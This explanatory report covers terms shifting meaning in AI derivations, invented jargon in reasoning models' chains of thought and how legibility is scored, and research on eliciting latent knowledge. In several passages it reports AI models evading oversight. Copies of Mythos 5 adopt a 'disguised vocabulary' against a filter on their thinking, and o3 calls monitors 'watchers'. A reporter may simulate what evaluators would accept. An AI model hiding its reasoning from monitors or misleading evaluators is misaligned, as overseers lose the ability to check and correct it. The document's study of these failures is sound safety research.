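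The chance that a term's meaning shifts at least once in a derivation depends heavily on whether shifts at different reuses are independent. If every derivation had exactly two unnoticed shifts at random places among its 200 reuses, the chance at each reuse would still be 1%, but every derivation would contain a shift. If 1% of derivations shifted at every reuse and the rest never did, only 1% would contain a shift. A more realistic possibility is that some terms are much more confusing than others. If half of all terms never shift and the other half have a 2% chance at each reuse, the average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one shift over 200 reuses of a randomly chosen term falls to about 49%.

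Many shifts would also be harmless, as the one in the calm example would have been with a looser conclusion. If only one shift in ten affects the conclusion, the chance of such a shift is 0.1% at each reuse, and the chance of at least one over 200 independent reuses is about 18%. That is still high for a derivation intended for use in a safety decision.

### What researchers have measured

The 1% figure is only an illustration. There seem to be no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often language models change the meaning of a term within a long argument. The closest evidence comes from shorter tasks and other kinds of text.

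In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models that are now old to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. They then asked the same model in a separate query whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means random guessing, scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time. In a related test, seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even when they got the definition right, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example meeting certain constraints.

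*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) ran similar tests with 491 concepts on ten models, most of them newer. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when they judged a single valid example they had written, and 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. The more consistent models tended to repeat more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in a separate medical dataset, although consistency did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong. A reviewer should therefore not take steady usage as a sign that a model is right, since a term can keep the same wrong meaning throughout.

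Both studies compare pairs of short prompts about familiar concepts, so their rates may differ considerably from the rate for the 200th use of a coined term. Other studies examine longer texts, though not arguments. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counts consistency errors per 10,000 words in AI-written stories and reports that most models still make a considerable number. *TermJudge* (2026) checks each occurrence of a specialised term in a translated document, including whether the translation merges two terms that the original kept apart. A study of derivations could combine these methods by checking every occurrence of each coined term and reporting the number of shifts in meaning per 10,000 words.

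A study of whether a term has changed its meaning would need to measure more than changes in wording. As Ismailov and Asanova added jargon to their programming tasks, the models' explanations moved further from the original ones, but more than half of the substantially changed explanations came with programs that still passed the original tests.

### Ways to hold a meaning fixed

The simplest defence is a fixed glossary that defines each coined term once, so the reviewer can reject any step that needs a different meaning. With "calm" in the glossary, the reviewer of Lemma A can add the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … to itself, get 0, 2, 4, 6, …, and see that the result is not calm. If the reviewer is an AI, the glossary should state its definitions without hedging. In translation tasks, *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) found that models used a supplied meaning in 75% of cases when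 the prompt introduced it with "means", but in only 57% when the wording was "may mean".

A single ordinary use of a word can override an explicit definition given earlier. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested 870 pairs of words on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and asked it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray …". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. But if a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the redefinition and the sentence to complete, the model went back to preferring the original word. This evidence comes from a small model and an artificial task.

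How much a glossary helps also depends on the document. When Wu and Xiao supplied the source definitions for their fictional businesses, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 70% to 97%. With real contracts, GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose only from 79% to 84%. It corrected 163 of its 320 errors when given the definitions, but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The gain was smaller perhaps partly because contract definitions refer to other parts of the document, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. A reviewer also should not fill a gap in the glossary with a guess. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote its own definitions from general knowledge, its accuracy on the fictional businesses was only 71%.

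To make sure they apply the glossary, a reviewer can substitute the definition at each use. Lemma A then reads: "If neighbouring terms differ by at most 1 in each of two sequences, they differ by at most 1 in the sum," which is plainly false. Expanding every coined term completely can make a derivation impossibly long, but checking "calm" for drift only requires replacing it with its definition. The reviewer leaves any coined terms inside that definition as they are and checks them separately. If the definition is ten words long, 200 uses add about 2,000 words. Proof checkers prevent this kind of drift by binding each name to one definition, but *Lean Atlas* (2026) points out that they can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant.

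Substituting the definition doesn't help when the derivation doesn't include one, or when the reviewer suspects that the author was using a different one. The reviewer can then rename the term at each use and require proof that the versions agree. Lemma A becomes "the sum of two calm₁ sequences is calm₂", and Lemma B becomes "a calm₃ sequence starting at 0 is at most *n* after *n* steps". Applying Lemma B to the sum requires a proof that every calm₂ sequence is calm₃. If calm₂ means "bounded differences" and calm₃ means "differences of at most 1", no such proof exists, because 0, 2, 4, 6, … is calm₂ but not calm₃. Every calm₃ sequence is calm₂, but Lemma B can't be applied on that basis, so the reviewer has to check which direction the argument needs.

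If an argument uses a term 200 times, comparing every pair of versions would take 19,900 comparisons. The reviewer only needs to compare each version with one master definition, which takes 200. Comparing each version only with the previous one also works if the reviewer requires an exact match each time. But if the reviewer accepts close matches, small differences can add up, as they did with the pores.

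Renaming may also confuse an AI reviewer. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a name or predicate throughout logic problems with a new symbol, which cannot affect which conclusions follow. Averaged over six models, the verdict changed in 33% of cases. In one case, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text-summarisation system to be true, then answered "unknown" when abstract symbols replaced the meaningful words. A developer who used such a model to check a renamed derivation would see many verdicts change for reasons unrelated to drift.

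Another defence is to ask independent reviewers to work out the term's meaning from its use. One reads only Lemma A and its proof, and the other only Lemma B and its proof. Neither sees the glossary, because they might copy it. Each explains what "calm" must mean and says whether 0, 2, 4, 6, … is calm. The reviewer of Lemma A should answer yes and the reviewer of Lemma B no, which reveals the shift. The test case has to be chosen carefully, because both reviewers would agree that 0, 1, 2, 3, … is calm.

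This defence is weaker if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Without definitions, GPT-6-astra got 18% of Wu and Xiao's questions about the fictional businesses wrong, and DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% of those wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been 29%. Asking the same model again helps even less with some errors. Of 229 questions that DeepSeek V4 Flash first got wrong, it gave the same wrong answer to 93 in all ten further attempts.

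Requiring unanimous approval catches some extra errors. Kong and colleagues trained an AI verifier that rejected 77% of invalid proofs, and 85% when they accepted a proof only if all eight separate checks approved it. If the eight checks had been independent, each with a 23% chance of missing a flaw, fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 would have passed, but 15% did.

Still, restating a term has an advantage over the other defences because reviewers can try it without a definition, using only the passages where the word appears. Those passages may be all they have when an odd word turns up in a model's chain of thought.

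## Words that language models invent while reasoning

The best-documented odd words come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied its chains of thought that year while testing whether it would deceive people or break rules. They compared o3's word frequencies with those of ordinary web text and found extreme outliers such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that, on science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do.

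The meaning of these words depends on where they appear. In o3's sentence "This overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions", "overshadows" evidently means "overrides". In "They may test overshadow", the word is a noun and its meaning is unclear. Other passages seem to have no meaning, such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In one test, 100 of o3's 114 uses of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

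In March 2026, OpenAI described a less obvious change in versions of o3 saved before its safety training. As training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the scenario in its prompt. Word counts can find "marinade", but OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, probably because they look ordinary. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for various things related to deception, testing or alignment. A reader who took the name literally could wrongly conclude that o3 had guessed who wrote the test.

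This kind of meaning drift happens over the course of training rather than within one argument. By the end of training, o3 could use "watchers" with the same unusual meaning every time, so comparing its uses within a transcript would reveal no change.

### Scoring legibility

In 2025, Arun Jose tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Ten were reasoning models: six Claude models from Anthropic, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3. Jose split their chains of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and scored each one, giving higher scores to less legible text. A chunk that scored 3 had some condensed phrasing, while anything above 5 was difficult to monitor.

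One chemistry question is how many products can form in a reaction that starts with bromobenzene containing a deuterium atom (D). R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D" in a chunk that scored 5. A chemist could guess that "benz Sibelius" meant benzyne. R1 introduced its answer with "PHÂN Laoboot Answer is" in a chunk that scored 8.

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, though their final answers were always legible. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, almost never wrote illegible text. This suggests that the illegibility came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for attempts that reach a correct answer. Later chunks of reasoning tended to be less legible than earlier ones. Harder questions also produced less legible reasoning, even after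 Jose adjusted for length.

To test whether the illegible text mattered, Jose cut QwQ's reasoning at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, then made the model answer from the remaining text. It gave 36% more wrong answers. Jose concluded that the illegible parts were useful to the model. But the cut also removed any legible reasoning that came later, and a model that has to stop early will probably make more mistakes anyway. A fairer comparison would cut equally long but legible chains of thought at the same points.

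Jose also sampled 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether the less legible attempts were more often right. The average correlation was only 0.061, so illegible reasoning didn't seem to be generally better than plain language. It might still help on individual attempts. If QwQ becomes less legible when an attempt is already going badly, those attempts would be less likely to be right anyway, which could hide a benefit.

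Other people have questioned how typical these transcripts are. Some who have read many of R1's chains of thought say they are usually legible, and much more legible than o3's.

### Invented notation in Claude's training

The Claude models were the exception in Jose's study, but a newer one has since developed its own jargon. Anthropic's researchers used older Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts for the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June. In a few training environments, the newer model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long attempts. It typically returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

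The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, most long attempts at it began in understandable language and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic published an extreme example, full of skull emojis and strings such as "{6♠ 9♥}+1".

A reader can work out some of this notation. The puzzle appears to be a solitaire game like FreeCell, in which the player can park cards in a few spare cells. At one point the model wrote "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1" after adding the nine of hearts, then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}" and "FULL" after adding the four of clubs. The braces seem to list the parked cards, and the number after them seems to show how many of the three cells are still free. Elsewhere the model listed four cards in braces, followed by "FOUR" and four skulls, which fits this reading because there would be no cell for a fourth card. A card "drains" when it leaves its cell for a place on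 the board. Other phrases, such as "2♣-drains-only-at-crack", are harder to decode.

Anthropic also measured legibility outside training. Two AI models, one of them Mythos 5 itself, ran about 2,900 test sessions on Mythos 5. A third model scored each session for "illegible thinking", defined as thinking text that is unlike a human's and difficult to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher than the three earlier Claude models in the comparison. People who tried the model before its release also complained of dense writing that was hard to follow in places.

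The trend then partly reversed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported less illegible thinking than in Mythos 5 but slightly more than in Claude Opus 5. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the test sessions have limited coverage of very long tasks. Since the jargon in Mythos 5's training appeared during long attempts, the tests may miss the conditions that produce it.

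### Do the words do any work?

One view is that the odd words are shorthand that the model uses to solve problems. The card notation is the clearest evidence, because its count of free cells stays correct over several moves. Readers can also work out the meaning of "watchers" from context. And when DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, the model's performance fell slightly, as you would expect if mixing languages had helped.

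The rival view is that the words are habits left over from training. Reinforcement learning rewards everything in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and keeps wearing them. Similarly, Meta reported that when it trained a coding model, gibberish usually became rarer at first but could increase later when attempts that contained it happened to succeed. This view explains o3's repetitions better than the shorthand view does, since a fourth "illusions" in one sentence seems to add nothing. The examples OpenAI published from before o3's safety training contain odd words but not the long repetitions, so later training may have produced much of the repetition.

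An invented word can have a clear meaning without making the reasoning more efficient. While solving a puzzle about the order of events named after animals, DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg". The meaning stayed the same, but "Dog" is one token (the unit of text that models read and write) and "Dg" is two. A 92-token passage of this shorthand would have taken 89 tokens with the names written out. The model was probably imitating the look of human notes.

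Words that carry no meaning might still help a model reason. 1a3orn suggests that filler might help a model escape an unproductive line of thought. In one transcript, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returned to the task. Jose favours the idea that a strange word can trigger a useful next step without expressing any part of the reasoning.

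A model might also choose strange words to hide its reasoning. "Marinade" is poor evidence of this, because o3 used it about 20% more often on science questions than in tests of its alignment, where it had more reason to expect scrutiny. But Anthropic found one case of deliberate disguise. Several copies of Mythos 5 were working on maths problems in a shared workspace and kept shutting down each other's processes. Some wrongly blamed the shutdowns on a filter that searched their thinking for keywords, and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

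An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would take many unfinished chains of thought that contain an odd word, edit the word in different ways, and let the model continue from each version many times. They would also edit ordinary words in the same transcripts, because a model may do slightly worse with any text it did not write. The table gives each explanation's predicted effect on accuracy, beyond the effect of editing ordinary words.

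| Edit | Shorthand with a meaning | Leftover habit | Useful filler | Trigger for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the odd word | Falls | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Replace it with plain words that mean the same | No change | No change | No change | Falls |
| Replace it with an unrelated word | Falls | No change | No change | Falls |

The last column is ambiguous. If accuracy falls even when researchers substitute plain words, the odd word may be a trigger, or it may stand for a concept that the researchers have failed to translate. To help tell which, they could change what the text applies the word to. Suppose a chain of thought calls blade 638 dorvic and blade 639 not dorvic. Swapping the two labels should often change which blade the model recommends if "dorvic" carries information about the blades, but should make little difference if the word is only a trigger.

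There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on o3's vocabulary. Outside researchers can't edit o3's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b does not use these words. Researchers could instead run the experiment on the illegible parts of QwQ's reasoning, since its weights are public.

The best guess is that some of these words have meanings and others are habits. The card notation and "watchers" almost certainly have meanings, although it is less clear how much they help the model. "Marinade" looks mostly like a habit. "Overshadow" is probably both, since o3 used it sensibly in some sentences and repeated it pointlessly in others.

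### When a conclusion depends on the word

A reviewer can often ignore the vocabulary of a model's private reasoning. For example, the answer to a card puzzle is a list of moves, and anyone who knows the rules can play through them without learning what "drains" means. But the engineer cannot ignore "dorvic", because it appears in the premises of the argument.

The transcripts are therefore fairly good evidence that models can pick up new words and new meanings during training without anyone teaching them, unlike in experiments that deliberately add words to a model's vocabulary. They are weak evidence that models rest their stated conclusions on concepts that people lack. Every odd word that readers have decoded has had a plain equivalent, such as "overrides" or "whoever is checking". That isn't very reassuring, though, because a word for a concept that people lack would be among those nobody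 had decoded, and it might look just like gibberish.

A readable final answer can also leave out a concept that influenced it. The blade system might pick blade 638 because it called the blade "dorvic" in its private reasoning, then tell the engineer it chose the blade for its wall thickness. Anthropic looks for mismatches like this by scoring whether a model's thinking would surprise, in an important way, someone who had read only its output. Mythos 5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, even though its thinking was less legible.

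A private word matters more when the reviewer is monitoring the model's behaviour. Suppose o3 writes that its work must "appear plausible to watchers", and a monitor has to decide whether o3 is trying to avoid being caught. Even if the task has nothing to do with watchers, the monitor's conclusion depends on what o3 means by the word.

Current measures of legibility don't test whether a reader knows what a term means. Some count unusual words or characters. Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. But the foreign words often made sense in context and could easily be translated. When Mythos 5 put the Chinese word for "prove" in the middle of an English sentence, it made the text harder to read but introduced no unfamiliar concept.

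The three-line dorvic argument has the opposite problem. Its sentences are short and grammatical, so a grader like Jose's would probably rate it as highly legible. A word count would flag "dorvic", but it missed "watchers" and might also have missed "stable" if the system had used that word for the blades instead.

Anthropic also tested whether the chain of thought contains the substance of the reasoning. The test uses maths and physics questions with a limited number of known solution paths, and a judge model checks whether the chain of thought mentions one of them. Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models, which suggests that a monitor can still find familiar ideas in its denser text. But the test works only when people already know how to solve the problem, so it can't be used on a derivation whose main step relies on a new concept.

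A direct test of grounding is whether readers can apply the term to cases that the text does not mention. Someone who has worked out the card notation could write the correct string for a new position with two parked cards. An engineer who understood every other word in the dorvic argument could still only guess which of two new blades is dorvic.

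## When the AI's picture of the world does not match the reviewer's

An *ontology* is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to model the world. A turbine engineer's ontology includes blades, pores and cracks. In an *ontology mismatch*, either the AI or the reviewer has a concept with no clear counterpart in the other's ontology. The engineer has no counterpart for "dorvic", for example. The AI's model may also contain nothing that corresponds to "crack", in which case it is hard even to say what an honest answer to "Will this blade crack?" would be.

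Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe several forms of mismatch. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. It might also reason at a higher level than people do, using principles about how ideas spread to predict how a society will change, without reference to what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, where much of the AI's computation matches nothing a person would recognise as a concept. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, describes the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

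### The SmartVault

Their main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it by comparing many possible sequences of actions. The system's *predictor* forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each sequence, and the system carries out one whose predicted video would look good to a person.

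A video can look good even though a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast such a video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft somehow. Extra cameras would help, but the system might find actions that make their footage misleading too.

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training:

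- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in the simple scenarios, but if a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people mislabel even one of the simple scenarios, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

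You can also think of the human simulator as using familiar words in a new sense. It uses "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "someone watching the video would think the diamond is in the vault". The blade system might likewise use "sound" to mean "an inspector would find no crack". Both new senses agree with the ordinary ones in every case that people can check.

### Extending what people understand

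Christiano and colleagues look for solutions by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. One coherent failure, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal. They set this standard because they want methods that still work once AI systems are far more capable than people, when there may be little time to fix a method that fails.

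The builder might start by asking a trusted person to sabotage the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could discover, and the saboteur uses number 9. An observer who thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer will give a wrong answer in training. A blade manufacturer could similarly seal a known flaw inside a blade, where inspectors can't see it.

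The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws. This reporter reasons better than any human observer, but it still uses only human concepts. It would miss an attack that relied on physics nobody has discovered, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

**Doing science.** The builder's next idea is to give people the missing concepts. AI assistants would help them run experiments, test hypotheses and study the results, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". Once people understand the transistor effect, they can stage attacks that use it and label those attacks correctly. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the proposal's favor, that methods such as debate and amplification produce assistants that do science well and describe the results honestly.

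The breaker's counterexample is that *gradient descent*, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, may need fewer resources to acquire knowledge than science needs to explain it. For instance, a future version of AlphaFold might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the resources required by a system that can also explain why they fold that way.

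Christiano and colleagues want honesty to add little to the cost of training, so that developers have no strong reason to skip it. Suppose it costs $100 million to train the predictor and $1 billion to explain everything it has learned. If the developers can spend only $10 million on explanations, people will learn only a small part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people will still miss any attack that depends on the rest. Christiano and colleagues have not shown that explanation would cost more than training. They say a builder could defeat this counterexample by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but they don't see how to make that argument.

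**Imitative generalization** is a speculative method that might let people directly use the knowledge gradient descent finds. It considers many possible changes to people's model of the world and trains an AI to predict what forecasts they would make after adopting each one. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. In the SmartVault, the developers would hope for a change that adds the transistor effect without altering the concepts of "diamond" and "robber".

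The breaker replies that the best model may not include the concepts of diamonds or robbers. People who used this model could predict the video very accurately and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues add that the search might keep the names of familiar concepts but change their meanings. They consider this just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. If the new model has no "diamond", people at least know that they can't answer the question, but if "diamond" now means a diamond-shaped patch on the camera image, they will answer confidently and may be wrong.

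An engineer who reads in a derivation that blade 638 is "dorvic" will stop and ask what the word means, but one who reads that it is "sound" probably won't. Checking for equivocation won't reveal the difference in meaning if the system uses "sound" in its unusual sense throughout. The engineer needs a case where the two senses give different answers, such as the blade with the sealed flaw. If the system has information about the flaw and still calls the blade sound, it is using the word differently from the engineer.

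Christiano and colleagues see some hope of solving the problem, because people can study a model directly once they have it. They imagine aliens giving us the program that runs our universe, along with a way to turn its output into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but once we had it, we might need only a few years to work out which parts correspond to people and tables. The right match might be obvious once someone found it. But they also want to explain how to recognise the right match in any model, and nobody has done that.

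### Why making the answers true is not enough

Even if the developers could guarantee that the reporter only translates, it might give words the wrong meanings. A reporter that translates assigns each word to something in the predictor's computations and answers according to the state of that thing. But training still rewards it only for agreeing with the human teacher, so it may settle on any assignment that makes the teacher's answers true. For example, "diamond" could end up referring to the predictor's representation of eggs if that fit the answers better.

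When a predictor is large, many rules based on its internal signals can match the teacher's answers by luck. Suppose it has 1,000 signals, each either on or off, and the teacher has answered 20 yes-or-no questions. There are about 166 million rules of the form "answer yes if an odd number of these three signals are on." If the signals behaved like independent coin flips, each rule would have a 1 in 2^20 chance of matching all 20 answers, so about 158 would match by luck. Ten more answers would probably eliminate all of these. But there are about 1.4 quadrillion such rules that use six signals, and more than a million of those would match all 30 answers.

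Developers can reduce this problem by favouring simple rules and collecting more answers. However, a reporter could also predict the teacher's answers and then choose meanings that make them true. Collecting more answers doesn't rule out this strategy if the answers are consistent, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation.

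A glossary can mislead a reviewer. If an AI system sees which 20 sentences about "sound" blades an engineer has accepted, it can define "sound" so that all 20 are true. Those sentences then provide no evidence that the definition is right. The engineer should insist on seeing the definition first and then test it on new blades.

One possible remedy is to train the reporter on the judgements of interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a neural network do. The reporter would have to explain particular parts of the predictor, so it could no longer treat them as blank symbols. Researchers could also track when each internal concept first appeared during training, much as historians trace a name to its first use. But the reporter would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes, and interpretability may not yet be good enough to provide the training data.

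### Extending human concepts to strange cases

Sometimes the reviewer's own concept doesn't settle the answer. Swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but it is less clear what to say if someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to clear cases and call this the "narrow" version of ELK.

Staying within this restriction may be difficult. Suppose a method learns from cases people can label and produces a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people could not label. We could then add the new cases to the labelled ones and run the method again. If it kept working, it would eventually answer every case, including very strange ones.

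The right answer in a strange case can depend on what people want the concept for. Imagine a surgical robot that turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog will starve because its body can't use ordinary food. It would be dangerous to call this dog healthy, but a mirror-image diamond is still a good diamond. It is hard to see how a reporter could learn this difference from labelled examples of ordinary dogs and diamonds, since the examples don't show why people care about either.

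This does not prove such a method is impossible. It might stop finding new cases before it reaches the strange ones, or it might answer "unclear", which would let a cautious planner avoid those situations. Small errors would also accumulate from round to round.

The argument does show that extending a word can involve a decision as well as a discovery. Suppose a new alloy contains tiny gaps that close when the engine heats up. If the system describes blades made from it as "not cracked" in a derivation, it has decided which gaps count as cracks, and the engineer should know that it did.

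### When a translation must exist

So far, the worst case has been that the AI's model contains no counterpart for a human concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts always have one, under certain assumptions. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables must account for everything that the observations have in common. One agent's concept is then certain to be a function of the other's variables if it meets two conditions:

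- *Redundancy*: each observation is enough by itself to reveal the concept's value.
- *Mediation*: once you know that value, the observations tell you nothing more about each other.

Temperature meets both conditions in a gas that has settled to an even temperature. You can work it out from any large enough chunk. Once you know it, you can't learn anything more about a distant chunk from the detailed motion of the molecules in this one.

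The chunks share the temperature, because each one reveals it. The other agent's variables account for everything the chunks share, so they must determine the temperature. The guarantee requires this redundancy, because the other agent could use the full state of a single chunk as its hidden variable, and that variable determines the concept only if one chunk is enough to reveal it. If the conditions hold only approximately, the results still hold approximately.

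These results are more reassuring about whether an AI can represent our concepts than about whether we can represent its concepts. Suppose each small patch of a scan reveals whether the blade is dorvic, and the patches are otherwise unrelated. An engineer who could fully explain why the patches resemble each other would already have concepts that determine which blades are dorvic. But a real engineer may never have noticed the resemblance. The engineer's predictions would then differ from the system's, and the theorem wouldn't apply. It also doesn't apply if "dorvic" depends on a pattern that appears only in the blade as a whole. Even where the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, the translation could be extremely complicated.

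Wentworth and Lorell also argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world much as their parents do. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people can recognise, and different networks seem to develop similar ones. This evidence makes it less likely that an AI would abandon familiar concepts entirely, but we can infer little from it about any particular new concept.

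### Modelling what the reviewer believes

Developers may be able to learn from a reviewer's mistaken feedback if they know what the reviewer believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that these people thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping.

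In this theory, a person cares about certain features and gives each one a fixed value, positive or negative. The true worth of an outcome is the sum of those values, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The person scores the outcome using the same values, but based on which features they *believe* are present.

Suppose a programmer gives a piece of code a score of 1, believing that it is valid and has no other important features, but it also has a security flaw. The programmer notices a similar flaw in another valid piece of code and scores it −4. Validity is therefore worth 1 and a security flaw −5, so the first piece of code should also have scored −4. The developers can correct its score even though the programmer never noticed its flaw.

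If the programmer had never spotted any security flaw, the scores would have been the same whether flaws were worth −5 or +5. The developers might then train an AI to write insecure code. Adding more code in which the programmer missed the flaw wouldn't help.

The ambiguity about the programmer's values disappears if you can write the actual features of every possible outcome as a weighted sum of the features the person believed they saw in examples. In the code example, the first piece's actual features are the same as those the programmer saw in the second. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no ambiguity remains. Their condition requires the person to recognise each possible bad feature at least some of the time. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill a gap, for instance if the developers already know how the value of one feature relates to the value of another.

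For the blade system, this is partly reassuring. The engineer cares about effects such as cracking, not about whether a blade is dorvic in itself. To learn how much the engineer dislikes cracks, the developers need examples in which the engineer recognises a crack, and these don't have to involve the word "dorvic". But the developers can't tell from the engineer's dislike of cracks whether blade 638 will crack. For that, they still need a trustworthy prediction, or a reporter that translates the system's prediction honestly.

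The method also requires developers to know what the reviewer believed. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate substitute for the true belief model can work if it can represent the same values and feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. To make that model share the reviewer's blind spots, developers might prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal.

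In the SmartVault example, a human simulator is dangerous because it can be mistaken for a translator. Lang and Forré also want to simulate the reviewer's beliefs, but they would do so openly, to correct the reviewer's feedback.

### Results from 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof of part of the SmartVault problem. It distinguishes a *truthful* answer, which is correct, from an *honest* answer, which gives what the system considers most likely. A weather system that has no direct measurement of sunshine can honestly say "sunny" and be wrong.

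They prove two results about AI systems that perform optimally in every situation:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such system will give the answers that the evaluator would accept, including the wrong ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in new situations, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. This holds for any training method that has no preference among systems that do equally well in training.

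The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. A developer might avoid it by examining the system's internal computations or by finding a method that favours direct translators. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without ontology mismatch. They leave open what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your own model of the world.

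Other recent work looks for knowledge inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) locates the parts of a language model that seem to carry a fact, checks that they do, and adjusts the model's internal activity to bring the fact out. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's ordinary answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model, which has access to the model's internal states and can reveal what the model knows. Both results suggest that developers can uncover knowledge missing from the model's ordinary answers, but such methods are hard to test on a concept that only the model has.

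*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good the oversight is each time. In deployment, developers can then ask for behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could fail if the model represents an ideal evaluator as just a very careful person with ordinary human concepts, like the reporter that checks for all 100 software flaws.

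*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system with separate ways of asking what is true and what a person would say, which directly addresses the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. However, this covers only beliefs the system can put into words. The paper acknowledges that ELK is not fully resolved, but its safety argument does not depend on a full solution.

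### Which worst-case assumptions apply to visible reasoning

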